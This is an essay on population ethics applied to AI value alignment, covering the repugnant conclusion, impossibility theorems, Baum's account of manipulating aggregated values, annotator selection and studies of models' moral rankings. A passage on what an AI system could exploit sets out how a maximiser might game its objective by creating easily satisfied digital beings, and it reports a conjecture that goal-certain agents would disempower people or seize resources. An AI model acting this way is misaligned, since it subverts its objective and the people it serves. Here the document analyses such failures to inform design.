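Suppose a system can bring about one of two futures. In X, ten people each have a welfare of 8. In Y, those ten people and twenty additional people each have a welfare of 4. A life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so everyone in both futures has a life worth living. In the table, wᵢ is the welfare of person i, n is the number of people, and c is a fixed *critical level*.

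| View | Value of a population | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Σ wᵢ | 80 | 120 | Y |
| Average | Σ wᵢ / n | 8 | 4 | X |
| Critical-level, with c = 3 | Σ (wᵢ − c) | 50 | 30 | X |
| Person-affecting | Σ wᵢ, counting only people who exist in both | 80 | 40 | X |

On the total view, Y is better because the twenty extra lives add 80, while the original ten people lose only 40. The total view is simple, and it explains why it would be bad if humanity died out painlessly. But it can require everyone who already exists to accept a worse life so that more people can exist.

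The average view avoids this but has strange results of its own. Starting from X, creating a thousand people at 7 would lower the average to 7.01. Creating one person at −2, whose life is worse than nothing, would lower it only to 7.09. So on the average view, it is better to create the miserable person than the thousand happy ones.

On the critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above c. X is better whenever c is more than 2, since 80 − 10c is then larger than 120 − 30c. If c is 3, a life at 2 makes the world worse even though it is worth living. Creating twenty such people would be worse than creating one person at −10, because it would lower the total by 20 rather than 13. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction, also describes variable value theories, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

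The person-affecting verdict depends on the claim that X cannot be worse for the twenty extra people, because in X they never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Many couples think about children this way. They may want a third child, but they don't believe they would wrong anybody by stopping at two.

The same reasoning goes badly wrong if the possible child would be in agony all her life. If existing cannot be better for her than never existing, it cannot be worse either, so her suffering gives nobody a reason not to create her, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. A defender can add that bad lives count against creating someone even though good lives don't count in favour, but then has to explain the difference.

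### Choices that change who is born

Person-affecting views also have trouble with choices about which people will exist. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, retells Derek Parfit's example of two women, here called Ruth and Joan. Ruth is three months pregnant, and her child has a defect that will make its life significantly worse, though still worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it. Joan is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same defect, which no pill will help, but if she waits three months, her child will be healthy. Ruth does not take the pill, and Joan conceives now.

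Most people think both women acted wrongly, and Parfit thinks they acted equally wrongly. Ruth's child can complain that she would have been healthy if her mother had taken the pill. Joan's child has no such complaint, because if Joan had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. The *non-identity problem* is that Joan's choice seems wrong even though it is not worse for anyone.

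Singer applies the same point to climate policy. If rich countries keep burning cheap fossil fuels, people in the twenty-third century will have worse lives than the people who would have lived then under a greener policy. But the two policies would lead people to work in different places, meet different partners and have different children, so the people of the twenty-third century would never have existed without our pollution. If their lives are worth living, then on a person-affecting view they have no complaint, yet the policy still seems wrong.

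Suppose a designer gives future people standing by having an AI system take some of its aims from whoever will be alive in 2200. The system's actions before then will partly determine who those people are, so it could justify almost any policy by producing people who approve of it.

The non-identity problem shows that a strict person-affecting view is incomplete, but not that creating a happy person is as good as helping one who exists. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, notes that Ruth and Joan each have one child whatever they choose. Parfit thinks we have as much reason to create someone who will live to 80, in place of someone else who would live to 60, as to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. It is much harder to believe that creating an additional person who will live to 60 is as important as saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although both add sixty years of life.

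### Is a satisfied preference a gain?

The numbers so far have represented welfare. For a system that serves preferences, the slightly different question is whether creating a preference and then satisfying it does any good.

Suppose everyone in X and Y has ten equally strong preferences, and a person's welfare is the number that are satisfied. X contains 80 satisfied preferences and 20 frustrated ones, while Y contains 120 satisfied and 180 frustrated. A system that counts satisfied preferences will choose Y. Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* for *antifrustrationism*, the doctrine that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. On this view only frustrated preferences matter, so X is better because it has fewer of them.

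Singer defends a similar idea with the example of thirst. We have a reason to give water to someone who is thirsty, but no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water. People sometimes create desires on purpose, such as by walking to work up an appetite, but Singer thinks they do this because they already want the pleasure of a good meal. On this view, each new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. This would explain why it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to create one who will be happy.

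The problem with the debt view is that nobody satisfies every preference. A girl who gets 99 of the 100 things she wants most still has one unsatisfied preference, so the view implies that it would have been better if she had never been born. Singer imagines a universe of several billion people who have love, friendship, meaningful work and art as good as Shakespeare's, but who die and cannot satisfy all their desires. On the debt view alone, a lifeless universe would be better because it contains no frustrated preferences. Singer rejects this, so he adds a second kind of value that does not depend on anyone's preferences, found in pleasure and perhaps in things like love and knowledge.

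McMahan objects more directly that if satisfying a desire only returns us to neutral, then satisfying desires can never make a life good. Satisfying thirst may only return us to neutral, and we want to end thirst only if we are going to be alive anyway. This seems false of the desire to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. Desires like these give people a reason to go on living, and having them is part of what makes life good. This view seems right, and suggests that a designer should not treat all preferences alike. But it also means that creating some preferences is a gain, which gives a system a reason to create more of them.

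### Could one baby replace another?

In 1896 the British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the *replaceability argument*. If creating a happy animal is good, a farmer who painlessly kills one pig and raises another equally happy one has not reduced the amount of happiness in the world.

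If Stephen's argument justifies killing pigs, it also justifies killing humans with similar mental abilities. Singer imagines parents who keep a clone of their child as an organ donor. The clone never develops mentally beyond infancy and lives happily until someone painlessly kills it for its organs. It would not have existed without the demand for organs, so someone could use the same argument to defend the practice.

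Singer has applied the argument to real infants. He discusses a newborn with haemophilia, a disease that prevents blood from clotting properly, in a passage from *Practical Ethics* reproduced in Peped's *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012). The boy's life will probably be worth living, but his parents will have another, healthier child only if he dies. If, to use invented numbers, he can expect a lifetime welfare of 60 and the other child 80, then on the total view the outcome in which the other child is born is better by 20. Singer's *prior-existence view* is a form of person-affecting view that counts only those who exist or will exist whatever we decide. This view protects the boy because he already exists and killing him would take away a life with more happiness than misery, as Singer explains in a passage quoted in *An Inclusive Litany* (1999).

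Singer argues that people who accept abortion followed by another pregnancy should not rule out replacement after birth, because a newborn is no more self-aware than a fetus. He adds that the argument fails if another family would adopt the boy, since his parents could then have another child without his death, and killing him would destroy a good life. So the total view gives him no secure protection, because whether his death counts as a loss depends on how many children other people are willing to raise.

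Singer does not think that people who want to go on living are replaceable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why they are not, if a utilitarian can let new preferences outweigh old ones. Singer answers that preferences are like debts, and paying off a new debt does not make up for leaving an old one unpaid. McMahan replies that this leads to a dilemma. Singer allows people to have children because the happiness in a child's life can outweigh the desires she will never satisfy. If happiness can outweigh frustrated desires, enough happiness in new people could outweigh one person's desire to live. If it cannot, having children is wrong. McMahan avoids the dilemma by rejecting utilitarianism and accepting a constraint against killing persons that applies even when killing would produce more good.

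McMahan partly agrees with Singer about newborns, though. He thinks we have a stronger reason to protect an existing interest than to produce the same good by creating someone, so he gives newborns more protection than Singer does. But on his time-relative account, a newborn's interest in living is weak, so a better life for someone else can sometimes outweigh it, especially if a congenital condition would make the newborn's own life unusually short or poor.

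A philosopher who responded to Singer's chapter argues that this underestimates what simple desires involve. An infant who wants someone to cuddle her can get that only if she stays alive, even though she has no idea of death. The same is true of a cow walking toward greener grass. This gives the infant an interest in at least the next few minutes. It is not clear that it gives her an interest in the next eighty years, which most people think she would lose if she died.

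### A newborn and a possible person

A newborn exists and a possible person does not, but most of the preferences the newborn will ever have do not exist either. She has never wanted a bicycle, a career or a vote. Her parents and teachers will help to determine whether she ever wants them, just as Mara's aunt and uncle would help to determine which adult she became. Here is how three views would treat the preferences that each of them might have later:

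| View | Later preferences of a newborn | Later preferences of a possible person |
|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | Satisfying them is a gain | Satisfying them is a gain |
| Person-affecting | Satisfying them is a gain, because she already exists | They give no reason to create her |
| Antifrustrationism | Satisfying them is no gain over never having them | Satisfying them is no gain over never having them |

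Only the person-affecting view treats people who exist differently from people who do not yet exist. It is also the closest to what most people think, which is that parents who ignore their daughter's future wrong her, but a couple who decide not to have a daughter wrong nobody.

Antifrustrationism has a worrying implication for a child who already exists. Suppose a system can raise a girl to have 100 strong desires, of which she will satisfy 90, or five modest ones, all of which she will satisfy. Antifrustrationism counts only the frustrated desires, so the system should teach her to want very little. A total view has the opposite fault, since the system could give her as many desires as it could easily satisfy. Neither view depends on whether the desires are worth having, so a designer planning a childhood will need some standard besides preferences for choosing which desires to encourage.

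Gustafsson examines a utilitarian theory that counts only actual people, and shows that someone's interests can begin to matter partway through a plan, once she exists. To adapt the idea to the ten people in X, suppose their AI system could create twenty digital workers, who would raise the welfare of each of the ten from 8 to 9 and have a welfare of 1 each themselves. While the workers are only possible, they don't count, so the plan looks good. Once they exist, they do count. The system can then keep the arrangement, for a total welfare of 110, or share everything equally so that all thirty have 4, for a total of 120. It chooses the higher total, so the ten end up in Y, with 4 each instead of the 8 they started with.

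A system that planned ahead would foresee this and never create the workers. But another system might look for a way to commit itself to keeping the workers at 1, so that it could create them. Designers who give no weight to beings before they exist should probably decide in advance what the system will owe those beings afterwards.

### The repugnant conclusion

On the total view, enough lives that are barely worth living can be better than any given number of excellent ones. For example, two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have twice the total welfare of ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019) describes finding a theory that avoids it as the central task of population ethics.

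The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid because people can reach it without starting from the total view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out Parfit's argument. Adding people whose lives are worth living does not seem to make things worse. Then making everyone equally well off, at a higher average than before, seems to make things better. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

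The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned arguments like this one into *impossibility theorems*, which are proofs that no ranking of populations can meet certain plausible conditions all at once. The simplest can be illustrated with four populations:

- A has 10 people at 100.
- B has the same 10 people at 101, and 1,000 more at 1.
- C has the same 1,010 people as B, all at 2.
- D has the same 1,010 people, all at 3.

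Each comparison relies on a condition that is hard to reject:

1. B is no worse than A, because the original ten are better off and the lives of the extra people are worth living.
2. C is at least as good as B, because a large enough gain for the worst off, together with perfect equality, makes up for the losses of a few.
3. D is better than C, because everyone is better off.
4. A is at least as good as D, because some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.

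The first three steps imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. If ten people seem too few for the fourth step, or a thousand too few for the second, the argument also works with larger groups.

Every view in this section either conflicts with one of the four steps or ranks the populations in a circle. The total view conflicts with step 4. The average view and a critical level of 3 both conflict with step 1, because on these views the thousand extra lives make the population worse. The person-affecting formula in the first table fits all four steps, but it makes B better than A, C better than B, D better than C, and A better than D. A system that used this formula to choose among the four could never settle on a best option, because there would always be a better one.

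In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius proves a stronger theorem, which replaces the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker and more convincing one. So accepting the repugnant conclusion is not enough to avoid the impossibility result. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, lists several other ways out, including counting extra people for less as their number grows, discounting the welfare of future people, and denying that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. According to the entry, these theories often avoid the repugnant conclusion but have other implications that are hard to accept.

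Some philosophers question the theorems. Arrhenius assumes that a finite number of small steps in welfare can connect any two lives. Someone who thinks that no number of small improvements could turn a barely good life into an excellent one can reject that assumption. Simon Knutsson objects that most of the theorems require a good theory to let gains for people who are already well off make up for someone else's suffering. Knutsson considers such trades immoral, so those theorems are no objection to a theory that forbids them. This is a good reply to those theorems, but it doesn't apply to populations A to D, where nobody has a bad life. Someone who shares Knutsson's view of suffering still has to decide which of the four steps to reject.

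### Should an AI system have a single utility function?

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and a system that maximises one chooses the outcome with the highest number. Numbers cannot rank outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so any utility function over populations violates at least one of the four conditions. Eckersley (2019) concludes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions in the strict sense.

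He thinks this matters well before anyone builds a superintelligence. A program that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades length of life, quality of life and fertility against one another. The same theorems apply to the quality-adjusted life-years that health systems use.

Eckersley considers several ways around the problem. Learning the function from human feedback does not help, because people who compare outcomes two at a time will express the same conflicting principles. Combining the principles is also difficult, because a weighting that suits small populations may not suit large ones. Suppose a designer scores populations by their total welfare plus 1,000 times their average. X then gets 8,080 and Y gets 4,120, which seems a reasonable compromise. But if Y had a million people at 4, it would score 4,004,000, and the average would hardly matter. A designer could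 instead accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in defending the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley considers this irresponsible for now, since there is no agreement on which one to accept.

His own proposal is to make the system uncertain. One version lets it treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. To avoid the contradiction, the system must be uncertain about at least two of the four comparisons, because any three of them settle the fourth. If it is sure of steps 1 to 3, for example, it has to conclude that D is better than A.

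The other version gives each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking of the four populations breaks at least one step, so the probabilities of breaking each step must add up to at least 100%. If the system is 90% sure of each of the first three steps, it can be at most 30% sure of the fourth. Spreading the doubt evenly keeps the highest chance of error as low as possible, at 25% for four steps or 1/n for a circle of n steps.

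A system like this could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and ask a human when the leading options are close. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their goals will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an uncertain system might still have reason to take them from people.

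The theorems have persuaded some writers on AI safety. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats Eckersley's argument and quotes Arrhenius's view that such cases seriously challenge the existence of any satisfactory moral theory. However, the theorems show only that every utility function has an implication most people dislike, not that utility functions are incoherent. The same is true of any other complete way of ranking populations, including a careful human's. Uncertainty also doesn't remove the need to act. Eckersley accepts that an uncertain system will sometimes violate the conditions, if only by doing nothing. For example, a hospital that waits for a human to break a tie leaves a patient untreated while it waits.

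Eckersley's argument is strongest against systems that push one formula to an extreme. The four conditions rarely conflict in an ordinary decision about a clinic, but they do when a system can create thousands of new lives to raise its score. Designers have the most reason to make a system stop and ask in cases like that.

### What an AI system could exploit

A system that maximises the total satisfaction of preferences can increase that total either by doing more for the beings that exist or by creating beings that are easy to please. Singer warns people who defend meat-eating on the total view that this view might require replacing nearly all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals, such as mice.

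Digital beings could need far less energy than mice. Suppose a program's only preference is for a counter to show an even number, and the energy that supports one person could run a million copies of it. Range normalisation gives each copy a score of 1 as long as the number is even, while a person with a good life might score 0.8. By using the energy for the programs instead of the person, the system would gain a million points and lose 0.8. Counting only sentient beings would exclude the programs if they feel nothing, but it would not exclude a mind designed to feel intense pleasure whenever the number is even.

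Carroll and colleagues' imaginary system incurred an initial penalty for changing Bob's preferences. Creating a new being doesn't incur even that penalty, because the being has no earlier preferences to violate.

A system that takes its aims from a vote is open to a different kind of interference. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways people could change the system's aims without changing its rules. If AI systems have standing, somebody could copy a program that shares their values. Doubling one program 33 times would produce about 8.6 billion copies, more than the number of people alive. Hackers might also change the values of every copy with one attack. Baum suggests that if artificial minds are this vulnerable, that may be a reason to deny them standing.

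Changing birth rates works more slowly. Suppose two groups begin with 50 members each, and couples average three children in one group and 1.5 in the other. After two generations, if everyone keeps their parents' values, the groups have about 112 and 28 members, and the first has 80% of the votes. Children often disagree with their parents, so the shift would usually be smaller. Baum notes that governments have already tried to influence who makes up their populations. Israel has long had a fertility policy that aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and many countries have forcibly sterilised members of particular groups.

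The most direct way to change whose values an AI system follows is to kill people. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI research and another that spends it on weapons. The first builds a very powerful system that follows the values of everyone alive, and the second kills the first country's people so that the system will follow the attackers' values. Past killing also affects the result. Indigenous peoples would probably be a much larger share of the population of the Americas if colonisers had not killed so many of them. Baum says they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other groups do, so a system that counts only the living gives those values less weight because of a genocide.

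### Safeguards and their costs

Designers could block some of these methods by changing who or what counts, but each change creates problems elsewhere:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of those with standing on a certain date | Gaining votes through births or copies | Excludes everyone born later, and ends with a list of dead people |
| Count only those who will exist whatever the system does | Raising the score with easily satisfied beings | Gives no reason not to create miserable ones |
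| Count frustrated preferences but not satisfied ones | Raising the score with easily satisfied beings | Rewards having fewer people, or people who want less |
| Make identical copies share one vote | Winning votes by copying | Somebody has to decide when copies have become different individuals |
| Require human approval before the system changes the population | Large changes that nobody agreed to | People who do not exist yet cannot take part in the decision |

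Fixing the list on a certain date would probably harm children most, because within a few years no young child would have standing. Eckersley mentions a related worry that systems that learn by pooling the preferences of existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". A designer could add each child to the list at birth, but that would restore the incentive to have more children.

Sharing a vote works better for identical copies than for children, because the copies want the same things and so lose little by sharing. A system could give a thousand copies one vote and still count each copy's interests separately. If the copies can feel pain, for example, hurting all of them is presumably worse than hurting one. But an owner could alter each copy slightly and ask for a thousand votes. A rule against this would have to measure how different two minds are without halving the votes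 of human twins who agree about everything.

A system could combine the rules about whose preferences count by giving no credit for new satisfied beings, giving full weight to the suffering of any being it creates, and protecting everyone who already exists. That would stop it from filling the world with contented programs and still discourage it from creating miserable ones. But the combination would also count nearly every new life as a loss, since almost everyone suffers at some point. People would then have to keep decisions about having children out of the system's control.

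None of these rules discourages killing voters. Baum proposes three tests for whether a manipulation is bad: whether the existing social choice process opposes it, whether it makes the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation worse, and whether an independent ethical theory condemns it. If only living adults have standing, killing some of them passes the second test, because the dead lose standing without any change to the rules. In a dictatorship whose laws do not come from any social choice process, it passes the first test too. Only an independent ethical theory would then condemn it, which is why Baum argues that AI ethics should not rely on social choice alone.

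Baum therefore suggests a system that would mainly maximise the total welfare beings experience, and would follow people's aggregated values wherever this did not significantly reduce that total. Killing voters would then usually fail, because it would destroy a great deal of welfare. But as Baum acknowledges, someone could also manipulate the welfare total by altering beings' capacity for happiness. And if the total includes beings the system creates, it could still lead to the repugnant conclusion.

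## How do present AI systems treat children and other disputed cases?

Developers of today's AI systems decide piecemeal whose preferences count, when they recruit annotators, write instructions for their models and choose who may open an account. They have not settled on a rule like Baum's.

### Who supplies the preferences?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect preferences from a wider range of people than usual. They paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers, and checked that everyone was over 18. They also asked participants in a survey to describe their values, and suggested thinking of values they would want to teach their children.

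*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the public wrote a model's principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers then trained one model on the most widely accepted statements and another on Anthropic's own principles. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

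The team also excluded adults who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter screened adults for competence, which modern elections avoid doing.

To choose the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into groups that voted alike, then multiplied together the share of each group that agreed:

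score of a statement = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

The team found two groups of participants. If 90% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the cut-off of about 0.72. If children had taken part and formed a third group, the same statement would have needed support from about 89% of them to stay in, however few they were. Under simple majority voting, adults could have outvoted them. In practice, the children might not have voted alike, and the team would probably have lowered the cut-off, since a third group reduces every score. Still, the effect of including children would depend heavily on the aggregation rule.

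For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Participants had to be able to read English, which rules out very young children whatever the minimum age was.

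OpenAI lists as a limitation that participants judged each kind of behaviour in isolation. For example, they could judge whether a model should write erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals afterwards and could correct for this, but in the ranking, children's interests counted only if an adult thought of them.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the same participants' reasons into lists of criteria for a good answer. A short version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria for each request. The researchers warn that this version often reflects the group's dominant views. A few children in a sample like this would probably have no effect on the short version, even if nobody had excluded them.

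Older children may have some informal influence through the ratings they give chatbots. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13, and in 2025 it trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of those ratings probably came from teenagers. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much.

Some organisations have asked younger children directly about AI. In Scotland, the Children's Parliament and the Alan Turing Institute worked with primary-school children on how AI affects their rights. Projects like this produce advice for policymakers and designers, but not the comparisons that developers use to train models.

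### Are adults' answers any better?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many adult annotators do not have genuine preferences about what they are rating. If so, the obvious reason to leave young children out, that their answers would be unreliable, also applies to many adults. Decades of survey research show that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Two annotators may also mean different things by "helpful", so they seem to disagree when they are answering different questions.

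Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent annotators affect results in two datasets, including PRISM. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency doesn't prove that someone has no preference, since people can reasonably change their minds. But if developers exclude children for being inconsistent, they should also worry about many adult annotators.

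A developer could test how consistent each person's choices are instead of checking their age. In the experiment with juice and potato chips, eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as university students, so presumably many would pass. A four-year-old probably would not, and a baby could not take the test.

Adults also disagree about how AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular value, but only 49% mentioned it, and they disagreed about what it meant. Most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. Some wanted a model to act like a human, and others objected to this. A lonely ten-year-old may care a great deal about whether a chatbot behaves like a friend, and adults have no agreed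 view that could substitute for hers.

### What are annotators for?

Whether developers are wrong to leave children out depends partly on why they consult anyone. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators.

In **extension**, annotators apply the developers' own judgement to more cases than the developers have time for. Coyne's example is an OpenAI team that wrote in 2022 that it was aligning a model to its own preferences. The team tended to turn away annotators who agreed with its judgements less than 75% of the time. There is nothing wrong with excluding children from this job, because a six-year-old would be bad at guessing what an OpenAI researcher thinks. But the developers remain fully responsible for the model's values and cannot say that the public chose them.

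Annotators give developers evidence, and the right annotators depend on the question. Developers should ask doctors, not children, whether medical advice is correct, but four-year-olds are the best source on whether a story frightens four-year-olds. If developers want to know what a community thinks, a sample without children describes only part of it. Coyne notes that someone can be a good judge of other people's views without sharing them, so a teacher might fill some of this gap, though she could report what her pupils find boring more reliably than what they worry about at night.

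Annotators have authority when they have a right to influence the decision because of who they are, even if their answers are no better than the developers'. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose authority depends on being chosen at random from the population or otherwise representing it. The absence of children matters most here, because a representative sample of adults does not represent everyone who will live with the result. More than a fifth of people in the United States are under 18.

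Most people accept the laws legislatures pass, even though legislatures face the same objection. But legislatures at least claim to act for children as well as voters, and voters can remove members who neglect schools. Annotators have no duty to act for children unless their instructions mention it. A developer could tell them to consider everyone affected, including those too young to answer.

Coyne also warns against claiming one of these roles while using another. If a company presents its model's values as the public's choice but overrules the public whenever the two disagree, it appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept. A company that calls a sample of adults "the public" makes a smaller mistake of the same kind.

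### What do developers tell their models?

Developers' written instructions treat children mainly as people to protect. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to treat a user by default as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be at least 18 but recognises that Claude may still talk to minors, for example through another company's product. If there are signs that a user is a child, Claude should lean toward answers that suit a child, but it should not guess someone's age from weak evidence.

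In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. Under these principles, models should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to find support offline, and avoid treating them as either small children or adults. Both companies forbid sexual content involving minors, whatever a user says.

These rules resemble the sliding scale in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A fifteen-year-old who asks for help with a story gets nearly the same response as an adult, but one who asks for advice on extreme dieting should get a different response. The teenager's preferences influence what the model does in the conversation, but she has no role in setting the principles that limit the model.

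A baby's case is different because she never uses the product. Suppose a mother asks Claude whether to let her six-month-old cry at night. The mother is Claude's principal, while the baby is only someone whose interests matter. If Claude takes those interests seriously, it should mention that a sudden change in the baby's crying may mean she is ill. Claude can learn what the baby wants only from the mother's description, so the mother acts as a proxy even if nobody has asked her to.

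Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the safety of vulnerable groups and the welfare of any nonhuman beings whose interests matter morally, but leaves open which beings those are. On contested political questions such as abortion, Claude should normally give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion. So a user who asks whether a fetus is a person will usually get a survey of views, which seems reasonable when informed people disagree deeply. But a model's actions cannot always be neutral. For example, an AI agent that manages a hospital's budget has to count some beings as patients.

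### How do developers treat the models themselves?

Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. It has asked Claude models for feedback on their constitution, and has committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences about future models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to claim confidently that they are conscious or that they are not.

Anthropic gives its models a small role in shaping the principles that govern them, although specialists are far more confident that a newborn is conscious than that an AI model is. An obvious practical reason is that Claude can read a long document and comment on it, while a newborn cannot. But this makes a being's influence depend on whether it can answer rather than on how likely it is to matter morally. A developer who consults a model in case it matters morally would have at least as much reason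 to appoint someone to comment on behalf of infants.

What developers teach a model about its own mind may also affect how it describes animals. Kim, Street and colleagues studied small models from 2024 in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026). Safety training had made these models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, and they also gave animals' minds much lower ratings than people did. When the researchers removed the effect of the training, the models' ratings of animals' minds moved closer to people's, but their ratings of human minds did not clearly change.

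This suggests that training a model to deny its own consciousness may unintentionally change how it treats another disputed case. It doesn't show that the models had been hiding what they really thought, or that either set of ratings was correct. Larger, newer models may also work differently.

### Species or intelligence?

The study by Jotautaitė and colleagues also tested whom models would save, using six dilemmas in which two patients are dying and there is medicine for only one. The patients were humans or chimpanzees, with either high or low cognitive capacity and an equal capacity to suffer. The researchers put each dilemma to seven models 50 times and compared the answers with those of 296 American adults in an earlier study. In the table, 1 means definitely saving the first patient, 7 means definitely saving the second, and 4 means no preference.

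| First patient | Second patient | Adults' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-capacity human | High-capacity chimpanzee | 1.7 | 4.0 for all seven |
| Low-capacity human | Low-capacity chimpanzee | 2.1 | 4.0 for all seven |
| Low-capacity human | High-capacity chimpanzee | 2.7 | 5.9 to 7.0 for five, 4.0 for two |
| High-capacity human | Low-capacity human | 3.2 | 1.0 to 2.4 for six, 4.0 for one |

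People favoured the human every time. Five of the models favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024), and DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 and Qwen3 (all 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (2025) showed no preference. This is further evidence that models may respond more to intelligence than to species.

For infants, the last row is probably more important than the chimpanzee results. When both patients were human, people only slightly preferred to save the one with higher cognitive capacity, while most of the models strongly preferred to do so. A newborn has much lower cognitive capacity than an adult, so a model that followed this pattern strictly would save the adult.

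None of the dilemmas involved an infant, however, and the pattern may not hold for infants. A newborn's low capacity is temporary, and models are trained on a great deal of text by people who would save a baby first. The researchers also point out that describing the patients' cognitive capacity may have led the models to treat it as important. If the descriptions had mentioned family ties or age instead, the models might have given those more weight.

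Other parts of the study suggest that custom also influences models' responses. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. On average, the models refused or objected 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but mostly complied when it was a pig, cow or chicken. Pigs are about as clever as dogs, so intelligence cannot explain the difference. The models seem to have learned which animals people in Western countries eat.

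In another test, the researchers showed 17 models 1,003 remarks that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. That is a fault only if using animals in these ways is wrong, and the test is based on that assumption without showing it to be true.

All the models tested on the rescue dilemmas are at least 18 months old, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The results are good evidence that models can rank beings in ways most people would reject, but weak evidence about how the latest models would rank them.

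### Sparing the young

The Moral Machine, an online experiment begun in 2016, asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) describes a dataset of 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In the original results, published in 2018, people's strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The character they spared most often was a baby in a pushchair, followed by a little girl and a little boy.

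This is roughly the opposite of McMahan's ranking, in which a newborn has much less interest in living than a twenty-year-old. It also conflicts with the view that moral status rises with mental ability. But the participants were volunteers who decided quickly about cartoon strangers, and they may have been moved by how helpless a baby is. The preference for the young was also weaker in some places, including much of East Asia. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age. So a designer who builds in the average preference would override many people who think a car should not consider age.

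Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, species and the number of lives at stake. For each factor, Takemoto measured how much it changed a model's choices and how much it had changed people's. Each model's overall distance from people, D, combines the nine differences:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₉²).

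Larger models were closer to people. D was roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the model's number of adjustable values, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. Models that reasoned at length before answering also did better, especially small ones.

We cannot tell from this how larger models treat the young. A model that differs from people by 0.1 on each of nine factors has a distance of 0.3, and so does a model that matches people on eight factors but differs by 0.3 on age. The second model might hardly favour children over the elderly. Also, being closer to the average person is an improvement only if the average person is right.

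*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested age in a more realistic setting by having each model choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given their ages, drinking habits and number of dependants. The models, from 2024 and 2025, usually agreed with most people that the younger patient should get it. But the youngest patient was 18, so this shows only a preference for younger adults over older ones.

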